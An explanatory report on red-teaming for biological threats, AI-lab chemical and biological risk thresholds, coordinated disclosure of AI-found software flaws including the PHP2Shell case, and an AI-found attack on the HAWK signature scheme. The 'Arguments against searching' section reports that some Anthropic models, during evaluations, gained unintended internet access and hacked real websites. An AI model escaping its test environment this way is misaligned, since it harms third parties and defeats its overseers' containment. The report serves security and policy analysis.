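Defenders cannot prepare for an attack they have not imagined, and the experience of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is evidence that experts overlook dangers in their own field. Khan and Thorat make the same point about DNA screening, because suppliers compare orders with databases of known dangerous sequences, which cannot include a threat that nobody has described. Natural viruses are also a poor guide to what people could make. Pannu and colleagues cite a 2006 report in which the US National Academies warned that evolution tends to favour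 viruses that coexist with their hosts, and that people could probably engineer something worse.

Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that knowing the specifics of a threat helps as much as people expect. They argue that the best response to many biological threats is one defenders should pursue anyway, such as cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccine methods. They base their own priorities mostly on historical weapons programmes and past experiments, and they bet that such priorities rarely depend on how a speculative threat would work.

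Their reply is convincing for general defences but much less so for specific ones, because the people who maintain screening software cannot repair a gap they do not know about. A sensible test of a proposed exercise is therefore whether its result would change what a particular defender does next. Many attacks on a defence pass this test, but many open-ended searches in biology do not.

Adversaries may also be searching for new attacks already. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said that it had banned their accounts. Anthropic said it could not assert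 that the scientists intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, so the cases are better evidence of opportunity than of intent.

Even if adversaries are searching for new attacks, that alone does not justify defenders searching and publishing what they find. One participant in the Munich exercise argued that states typically have the expertise to build biological weapons, so a defender's findings would add little to what they can do. Terrorist groups stand to gain more. The participants thought that earlier groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific skill or the authorities caught them first.

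Rediscovery can also be slow. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, even though the idea seemed obvious once stated. AI will probably shorten such gaps in biology, though nobody knows by how much. An adversary's search for new attacks is a good reason to warn the people who can build a defence, but a weaker reason to tell everyone.

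The remaining argument is that rules need evidence. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, one of Urbina's co-authors, thought the experiment could be a useful starting point for policy, and the team proposed waiting lists and other controls on who may use such software. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considered regulation premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to weapons. Her scepticism about the prediction is fair, but the evidence she wants would be hard to produce safely. The company would have had to pick the most promising molecules, make them and test them, and each step would have made the work more dangerous as well as improving the evidence.

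*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how much policymakers can learn about a risk without anyone inventing a new attack. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, modelled one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. The model's AI inputs come from two tests on known tasks. One is a controlled trial of whether AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the other, a panel of experts judges whether AI helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

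Righetti estimated that if an AI system crossed both marks and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were lower, at 0.6% and 8,000. All these figures rest on judgement and are very uncertain. Righetti's own range for deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

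This approach has a limit. Righetti's third threshold covers help in identifying viruses that could cause an epidemic, whether by discovering them or by spreading sensitive information that already exists. Adding this threshold raises the estimate of expected deaths to 50,000 a year, so much of the estimated risk comes from an ability that testers cannot fully probe without looking for new dangers themselves.

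### Arguments against searching

An exercise can create the hazard it set out to study. Even if Urbina and Ekins deleted their 40,000 molecules, they would keep what they had learned about producing them. Tests can also do harm directly. During Anthropic's evaluations, some of its models gained unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites on three occasions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's own account, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that Anthropic noticed only when it went back through its records. Anthropic did that review after the events at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

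Bakerlee and Alexanian use an invented case to show how early discovery can add risk. In it, one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and others will find it and discuss it widely in ten years anyway. If nobody reveals it sooner, the world faces that design for 20 of the 30 years. If somebody reveals it today, the world faces it for all 30, and that part of the risk grows by half. They put the increase at 2.5 percentage points of total risk. If the 5% is a share of the total, however, the total grows by 2.5% of itself, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. That is a smaller rise than theirs but still a large one for a single disclosure.

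Their case leaves out remedies, and including one shows when a search might help. Suppose a design would otherwise be rediscovered in ten years, and defenders need eight years to build a remedy once they hear of it. If everyone hears at once, the world is exposed for eight years whether that happens now or in ten years, so publishing early gains nothing. If only the defenders hear now, they finish the remedy two years before anyone else rediscovers the design. The benefit of searching early therefore depends almost entirely on keeping the result among people who can work on a remedy.

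The results of an exercise that searches for new attacks are hard to keep secure, because somebody has to hold them. Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage open-ended search even in small groups of trusted people, since vetting is hard. They mention Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. If an exercise uses a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model may also keep a copy of the conversation. Supporters of these exercises can answer that laboratories already guard dangerous material for years at a time, but files are harder to track than vials because nobody can be sure of having counted every copy.

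Results also draw attackers' attention to a threat. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in 1999 that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simply people could produce them. This is a single message, but testimony from attackers is rare in this debate, and it describes a group that took an interest without a leaked design. Organisers can reduce the problem by keeping an exercise quiet, but people will not spend money on a danger that nobody will describe to them. Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that this kind of caution is "awful" for understanding, since it hampers coordination and makes the field harder for newcomers to learn, but they still think it is the best default for people starting out.

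Lastly, some findings have no remedy, especially in biology. This is a strong objection to open-ended search, but it hardly applies to exercises on a defence, because they involve someone who can repair it from the start. Bakerlee and Alexanian themselves made an exception for tests of AI models. As of March 2024, they considered the published tests fairly responsible because the results could lead developers to strengthen their models and because the testers had studied known routes to harm instead of looking for new ones. The second reason is weaker now that developers also test for novelty.

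### The bind in thresholds for new weapons

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, CB-2, for models that could help a team develop a chemical or biological weapon that does not yet exist. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make them.

When testers check whether a model can help with known weapons, they compare its advice with what specialists already know. A test for new weapons has no such reference, so testers have to ask the model for ideas that nobody has had, and an expert has to judge whether they would work. The exercise produces little if the model fails, but if it succeeds, the transcript is itself the kind of hazard that the threshold exists to prevent, and only laboratory work could show whether the expert was right.

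Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the highly specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Experts who tested it found that it fell short in strategic judgement, original ideas and the reliability of its technical guidance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) reached the same overall conclusion from the public evidence, with several reservations. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, though it had given outside groups a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers.

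The reviewers also questioned an automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences. The people used for comparison could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of computing tools and a million tokens, which the reviewers valued at a half to a tenth of the cost of the people's time. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget, so the result may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

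How much novelty testers must look for depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic has changed. CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already give the relevant attackers significant uplift, but says they do not meet the new definition. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, records that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. On a plain reading it is more than that, because a model that gives significant uplift would seem to have met the old wording.

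thezvi worried that the new wording considers only the replacement of experts and ignores other ways in which a model might help. He also argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think that a particular crossing should not count. There is one thing to be said for the new wording from the standpoint of safe testing. Whether a model can do a specialist's work is something that testers can partly learn from difficult but harmless research problems.

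A company can also act before it has proof. Anthropic switched on stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post, describes a similar step with Mythos and Fable 5, when Anthropic added safeguards against novel weapons despite judging that the model fell short of CB-2. The post proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles that attackers face.

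Such levels would let testers stop well short of asking for a complete new weapon. But precautions taken under uncertainty also hinder legitimate biologists. CBS News reported that Fable 5 and other recent models restrict a wide range of dual-use research questions.

### Designing a safer exercise

Organisers can remove much of the danger by asking a narrower question. If they ask how many disguised orders a particular screening program misses, the exercise ends when they have a number, and the program's owner can repair it. A search for anything an attacker could do with an AI model has no natural end, and the most alarming findings may concern things that nobody can repair.

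Harmless stand-ins reduce the danger further. Khan and Thorat recommend benign substitutes for dangerous material, simulated environments, and legal and ethical review that involves law enforcement and government agencies. A stand-in is informative only if the defence treats it like the real thing, and organisers may not be sure that it will. Khan and Thorat acknowledge that a mild exercise may miss critical faults, while a severe one may cause legal trouble and conflict with research ethics, which usually forbids deliberately hazardous experiments. Specialists have reached little agreement on how much testing is safe, and no standard exists for what a realistic attack should include or what counts as an adequate repair.

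Urbina and Ekins decided where to stop after they had seen the results. A written stopping rule would have made them consider this before they ran the software. It would state what result answers the research question, and what kind of unexpected finding ends the work even if that question is still open. Someone outside the team should have the power to apply the rule, because people who have just found something remarkable have trouble leaving it alone. With AI, part of the rule has to be a technical limit, such as a cap on the number of outputs or a computer with no internet connection, because a program can generate thousands of candidates before anyone has read the first.

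Records should hold no more than the purpose requires. One study that Khan and Thorat summarise tested a standard tool for comparing genetic sequences and found that on average 34% of its results wrongly flagged a match with a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The researchers published that figure but not the cases in which the tool had missed a real danger, which would have shown readers ways past it.

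Publishing few details makes it harder for outsiders to check the conclusions, which is one of the complaints against Anthropic's CB-2 testing. To allow checking while keeping the details private, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggest that an outside assessor see all the private data, question the company and publish only a verdict on the risk. They base the idea on a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about a recent Anthropic risk report.

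The organisers should also agree on a disclosure plan before they start, when nobody has a finding to publicise or hide. The plan would specify who hears first, what they receive, how long they have to act, and what happens if no remedy exists. The last item is the most likely to cause a dispute later, as the H5N1 papers did. For DNA suppliers, Khan and Thorat propose adapting the coordinated disclosure that software companies use, so that when a fault is found at one supplier, the others learn of it confidentially. Suppliers have reason to hesitate, because customers may leave if they fear that their own designs will be shared along with the findings.

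Cost is a further obstacle. Few commercial suppliers are known to run such exercises, and outsiders cannot tell how thorough the exercises are or what they have found. Khan and Thorat want governments to pay for external tests and set common benchmarks, in an industry where falling prices leave little money for extra security. Otherwise, suppliers that search hard for faults must pay for the work and disclose awkward findings, while rivals can avoid both by not searching.

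## How software flaws found by AI are disclosed

Software has the most developed customs for passing on dangerous findings. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the people who can fix a flaw and then, after an agreed delay, everyone else. The network company Akamai writes in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* that the industry has worked on this process for 25 years and that it is not legally binding. It works only as long as the participants follow it, and AI has given them many more findings to handle at once.

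### From a suspected flaw to a public notice

Disclosure begins with a suspected, unverified flaw. An AI model may identify one by making a program crash, or by reading the code and explaining why it looks unsafe. Either method can produce false positives.

A person then checks the candidate. Anthropic, or one of six security firms it has engaged, reproduces the problem, judges its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) promised a similar review by security engineers for open-source projects that join the scheme of the same name. The check spares maintainers some of the worthless AI-written reports that already fill their inboxes.

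The next step is a private report to the software's maintainers. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation reassures them that "a report is not a breach" and that they decide what to do next. The foundation supports PHP, the programming language behind most websites. A report can still be dangerous if an attacker obtains it, because it often includes a working demonstration of the attack. A maintainer who pastes it into a public AI service for help with the repair also gives a copy to the company that runs the service.

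The maintainers then write a patch and test it. Many programs reach users through other organisations, such as the distributors who package versions of Linux, so maintainers often give those organisations the patch early, under an embargo.

In the last step, the maintainers release the patch with a short advisory, and the finder publishes a full technical account later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the finder publishes this account 90 days after discovering the flaw if there is still no patch. If a patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after its release so that users have time to install it. For a flaw found on 1 March, the account would appear on 30 May if there was no patch, or around 4 May if the maintainers released one on 20 March.

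The first limit pressures maintainers, who might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, sets a maximum of 90 days. The second limit protects users who are slow to update, but only if attackers cannot work out the flaw from the patch.

### How many findings pass each stage

The table sets out Anthropic's running totals for 2 November 2026 stage by stage. The percentages are this text's arithmetic.

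| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers after this check | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
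| Patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without the outside check. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, and Anthropic warns that these direct reports may include false alarms. As of May, it had sent only 1,129 of them. Sending more reports directly gets findings to maintainers faster, but it leaves part of the checking to them, and they have the least time for it.

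Part of the gap between 6,009 confirmed flaws and 1,862 reports exists because Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if it later learns that someone else had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The reporting backlog accounts for at least part of the rest.

Few reports have led to a patch. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic said that most of the reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure period, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers were overloaded. By November the share was 12%, although this figure covers flaws of every severity and includes an unknown number of recent reports. The disclosure period should have explained less of the shortfall by then, so overload probably accounts for much of it.

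### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would not release the model to the general public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) launch page, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, and in May it added that no other company had them either.

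The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic chose them all, which became a subject of dispute. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

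The published terms required little sharing from partners, who would exchange information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on whatever it could disclose. A partner could therefore keep quiet about flaws in its own products, as companies generally could before. The rule that kept findings inside the programme, which Anthropic later relaxed, restricted partners more than any duty to share did.

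By the first update, after six weeks, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

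Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could check, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. It had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source programs and had confirmed another 827 that it had yet to report. Large vendors were patching faster. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing for some time. But larger batches leave customers with more patches to test and install.

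Flaws are fixed fastest when the finder owns the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own programs. Open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers whom the finder has to contact first. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That average probably covers only finished repairs, which would leave out the 455 serious flaws that were still waiting to be patched.

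In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for fewer restrictions on its models. The programme now has three levels of access, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing's members move to a level called Specialized Access. Anthropic still vets applicants, but a security team can now get access without being one of the partners it picked in April.

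### Doubts about how new and how serious the findings are

Claude overrates the severity of some flaws it finds. By May, outside firms and Anthropic staff had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62%. The claim of more than 10,000 serious flaws among Glasswing's partners is harder to judge, since Anthropic published no breakdown and said it could not release details until users had the patches.

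By 2 November, Anthropic had publicly listed about 95 flaws with a CVE number, of which it rated 10 critical, 42 high, 35 medium and 8 low. These are the flaws whose disclosure window has closed, and they may not resemble the rest. The severity ratings also don't show what an attacker gains from each flaw. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in the launch announcement let an attacker crash a machine remotely, while the Linux flaws in the same announcement let someone with an ordinary account take complete control.

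It is also unclear how novel some AI-found flaws are. A flaw that has survived for decades is new to the public record, but in outside tests, other models could often recognise the same flaw once told where to look. Some were also partly known already. PHP's developers had noticed the first signs of the best-known AI-found flaw of 2026 two years earlier. The AI-assisted researchers showed that attackers could use it, which turned a neglected fault into an emergency. For threat knowledge, showing that a flaw can be exploited may matter more than noticing it first.

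### PHP, from the first report to the patch

PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites, including those built with WordPress. In 2024 its developers commissioned an outside security audit. While fixing the problems the auditors listed, one developer noticed signs of another flaw, according to @IT's Japanese article *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. Nobody had found a way to attack it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older software. The developers could not agree on a fix and gave priority to clearer problems. The PHP Foundation later called the delay a structural failure, as The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reported. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

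The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August it reported that the old fault could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. OpenAI identified the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI found one more on 18 September. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Wiz's report that a capable outsider could have found the flaws.

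The PHP developers prioritized the repair from 11 August while also handling many other reports, more than 100 of which were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. They gave Linux distributors the patches in advance and planned to publish everything at 14:00 UTC on 22 October.

An attacker tried to use the pair of flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on 17 October, before the flaws were disclosed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon logged the attempt on one of its honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers do. It could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Somebody inside the embargo may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently.

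At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers started to spread on forums and social media. The posts contained no technical detail and exaggerated the severity. One came from a self-employed consultant who later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a contact had wrongly told the consultant that there was no embargo, after hearing the same from someone else.

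Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) describes the hours that followed, based on the foundation's account. At 19:30 the PHP project published an advance notice and brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. About half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of the attack working. It took the video down, but copies spread and helped others investigate the method. At 07:41 the next morning, the security company Chainguard released software containing the patch, more than six hours early. Like the other distributors, it had received the patch in advance to prepare.

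Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but defended the decision in an interview with POLITICO, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*. He believed that attackers were already trying to use the flaws. Others in the group disputed this, and Lorenc conceded that it was a "grey area" how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo. Amazon's honeypots received the first of several attack attempts at about 02:00 that morning, which partly supports his belief, though nobody knows whether those attempts would have worked on a real website. The early release protected Chainguard's users but also gave everyone else, including attackers, a repaired copy to study.

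The advance notice gave the patch's timing and the flaws' severity but did not describe the flaws or name the affected versions, according to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026). Administrators had to assume that every installation was vulnerable. The European Union's cyber response team advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their public-facing applications from the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice. Germany's federal IT provider, the French interior ministry and the Dutch cyber agency all took sites down, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live*. Australia's cyber agency took down the site carrying its own guidance.

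### What happened after the patch

PHP released the patches at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Cloudflare had seen thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before. It saw tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions soon afterwards. Attempts are easy to make, and most of these failed. *What is PHP?* (Adam and Volz, 2026) reports that, a day after the release, the risk-analysis company Dataminr knew of no successful break-in and said most of the exploits in circulation did not work.

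One researcher's honeypots then captured a successful attack, which a second expert confirmed, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reported that the security company Check Point had traced attacks on its own products back to 30 October, some of which installed destructive tools. Suspected Chinese hackers also used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

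About three weeks after the patch, some specialists thought the alarm had been excessive. The consultant Daniel Card had seen no sign of mass exploitation and knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. He also warned that earlier break-ins might still come to light. The low count may mean that the flaws were hard to use on live systems or that the shutdowns and rushed patching worked, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell which.

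Many servers never received the patch. In mid-November the scanning company Censys estimated that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still vulnerable. The total is uncertain, because Akamai reported much lower estimates of the original exposure, from two million to more than five million machines. Servers went unpatched partly because they ran old software. Tom's Hardware reported that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions past their support date. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), the PHP team wrote basic patches for three of those versions, but server operators still have to install them.

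On 23 October PHP's developers disclosed another flaw and handled it very differently. It affected only an unusual combination of settings, so they told users which feature to switch off and left the patch for the next regular release. That release, on 19 November, fixed 18 flaws, seven of them critical, though none affected a standard installation. Announcing a flaw before releasing its patch can be reasonable when few people are exposed and they have a simple way to protect themselves.

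### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI used the two months of work on PHP to develop a general procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes the procedure's five stages.

First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch. They also use AI models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws. Second, the group warns selected organisations early so that, for example, a hosting company can test a temporary protection or a distributor can adapt the patch to an older release. Third, the group brings in governments. For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the US cyber agency CISA and foreign partners. Fourth, once the patch and the release plans are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, providers and operators. Fifth, after the release, the group publishes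 guidance and helps people install the patch.

OpenAI proposes deciding who learns of a flaw first by how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and the maintainers have the final say. Each recipient gets only what its job requires, so one might receive signs of an attack to look for in its network logs and another a working exploit.

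These tests would give priority to a hosting company that can protect a million websites over a business that runs one. That follows from the purpose of an early warning, but it also favours large companies, some of which sell security services and gain customers by being ready first. Akamai blamed the PHP disorder partly on participants who raced to publish before their rivals. A small foundation may also find it hard to refuse a large company that insists on joining the first group, especially if the company helps fund the work.

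The PHP case also shows that the tests do not prevent accidental leaks. Calif had proved it could handle sensitive information by keeping its finding secret for ten weeks, but it still posted the video by accident. Each stage that admits more people makes such a mistake more likely. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and has asked maintainers and researchers how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak.

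Under its plan, the group would reconsider the timetable if attackers started to use the flaw, the details leaked, a public patch revealed them, or a stalled repair put users at greater risk. The last condition would have applied to PHP in 2024 if anyone had known how serious the fault was. OpenAI also leaves open whether governments and operators may exploit a flaw to repair machines that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. This could help with abandoned servers, but it would also make breaking into computers a normal part of maintaining them.

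### A patch also reveals the flaw

Attackers work out what flaw a patch fixes by comparing the new version of a program with the old one. Fastly says in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that they routinely do this within hours of a release. Filters that block an attack can also reveal the flaw, because outsiders can send test requests and see which ones the filter stops. Fastly, which sells protection for websites, criticised a competitor for switching on such a filter before the PHP embargo ended. Fastly has a commercial interest in that criticism, but the technical point holds for any filter that the public can test.

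Comparing code before and after a patch used to take skill and time. AI makes this easier, but the evidence from PHP is mixed on how fast attackers now turn a patch into an attack. New exploits reached Amazon's honeypots within hours of the release, but most early attempts seem to have failed, and the first campaign that Check Point found began nine days later. It is still easier to make an exploit work in a laboratory than to attack someone else's server reliably.

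Withholding the finder's account for 45 days after a patch protects users less than it once did, because capable attackers start work when the patch appears. The delay still has some value, since the account helps less skilled attackers. The safest course is for every distributor to release the patch at the same moment, but this requires telling more people in advance, which raises the risk of leaks.

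It is less clear what should happen to the 90-day limit. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to find more complex flaws, which might take longer to repair. Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws is based on the risk that somebody else will find them. Both concerns are valid, and they conflicted in the case of PHP. Its repair took 71 days from Calif's report, which left 19 days under the 90-day limit. A strict 30-day limit would have run out on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported another way to attack the same software. Publishing the flaw when that limit expired would have exposed most of the web without a complete patch.

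The PHP case also gives a rough idea of what secrecy can achieve. Three research teams had found the flaws by late August, but the first reported attack attempt came 67 days after Calif's report. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. Still, the developers had those weeks to prepare a patch for software that most websites depend on. A project might publish such a report the day it arrives if it assumes that attackers' models will find the same bug anyway. If the PHP developers had done so, they would have gained more helpers but left those websites exposed while they argued over the repair.

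A short limit makes more sense when a patch is simple and few other products depend on the software. For a flaw like PHP's, a fixed date works better as a final limit, with earlier publication if attackers begin to use the flaw. The argument over Chainguard shows how uncertain it can be whether they have begun. A group could agree in advance who decides this and what evidence they need, so that one member doesn't have to decide alone overnight.

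### Announcing a report without its contents

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used products for zero-days, began a trial of announcing flaws before releasing their technical details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. The trial mainly aims to help companies that build the product into their own. For example, a phone maker that uses another company's component learns that a patch should be coming and can ask about it. The notices also let the public see which vendors are slow to patch.

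After Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw, its public ledger shows how severe the flaw is. The ledger doesn't name the affected program until the disclosure window closes, so users don't know what to prepare for.

Google's notices are more useful to defenders but carry a greater risk of directing attackers to the flaws, especially in small products. An attacker who learns that an operating system has a flaw still has millions of lines of code to search. Naming a small library may nearly reveal where the flaw is, and AI makes it easy to search all of its code for 90 days.

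PHP's advance notice was a more extreme version of this, announcing two critical flaws in one product less than a day before the patch. It set off a rush among defenders and attackers, though the leak had already started one. A routine notice about one of many products, with no severity score, should attract much less attention. Google could reduce the remaining risk by omitting the product's name when the program is small or very few companies need the warning.

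## How attacks on encryption found by AI are disclosed

The PHP developers could repair their program and release a new version. When the weakness is in an encryption method itself, the usual remedy is to stop using the method, and no single team can make that change for everyone. How much to disclose depends heavily on whether people already rely on the method. The best-known attacks AI has found so far are on a method that nobody had adopted and a weakened version of one that almost everybody uses.

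### When the method itself is weak

A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses it, and replacing the method is slow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which chooses methods that much of the world adopts, estimates that new ones take 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026).

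Public-key encryption methods are more at risk than symmetric ciphers. A symmetric cipher requires both sides to already share a secret key. Public-key methods let strangers agree on a key over an open network, and websites and messaging apps depend on them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that designers make symmetric ciphers messy and hard to untangle, while public-key methods need a neat mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. People have found only a handful of these problems, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be certain they are safe.

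Keeping a break in encryption secret protects less when spies have already recorded messages, because attackers who find the break later can still read them. Suppose a finder keeps quiet for two years while everyone moves to another method, and attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding the same break. For a software flaw fixed in those two years, the chance that attackers find it before the fix is about 21%. If recorded messages stay sensitive for ten years, the chance that attackers learn to read them in that time is about 70%. The 1% is an assumption, but the gap would remain at other low rates.

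A finder also cannot safely publish the method after users move to new encryption, because anyone with recordings of messages sent under the old encryption could then read them. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, are less exposed to this risk. Someone who breaks a signature scheme can forge signatures, but signatures don't conceal messages, so the break reveals nothing new in old recordings.

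### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's schemes if they become large enough. It was a candidate in a competition that NIST opened in 2022. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* that HAWK was one of nine schemes to reach the third round. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, had asked researchers on NIST's behalf to try to break the candidates and to look for errors in their security proofs.

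van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew an extra symmetry in the structure beneath HAWK could halve its security, measured in bits. Ludo Pulles is one of HAWK's designers. It was not known whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model ran in parallel, and one worked out the key idea after another had dropped it as infeasible.

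Anthropic announced that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half, but the technical paper's cautious estimates show a smaller reduction. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), Straznickas and Weis estimate that recovering a key for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed sizes, takes at most 2^108 operations, down from 2^150. For HAWK-1024, they estimate at most 2^182, down from 2^288. The exponents fall by 28% and 37%. A less cautious estimate in the same paper, which relies on unproven assumptions, gives about 2^81 and 2^146, close to the halving Anthropic announced. Even by the cautious estimates, both attacks would take too many operations for anyone to carry out.

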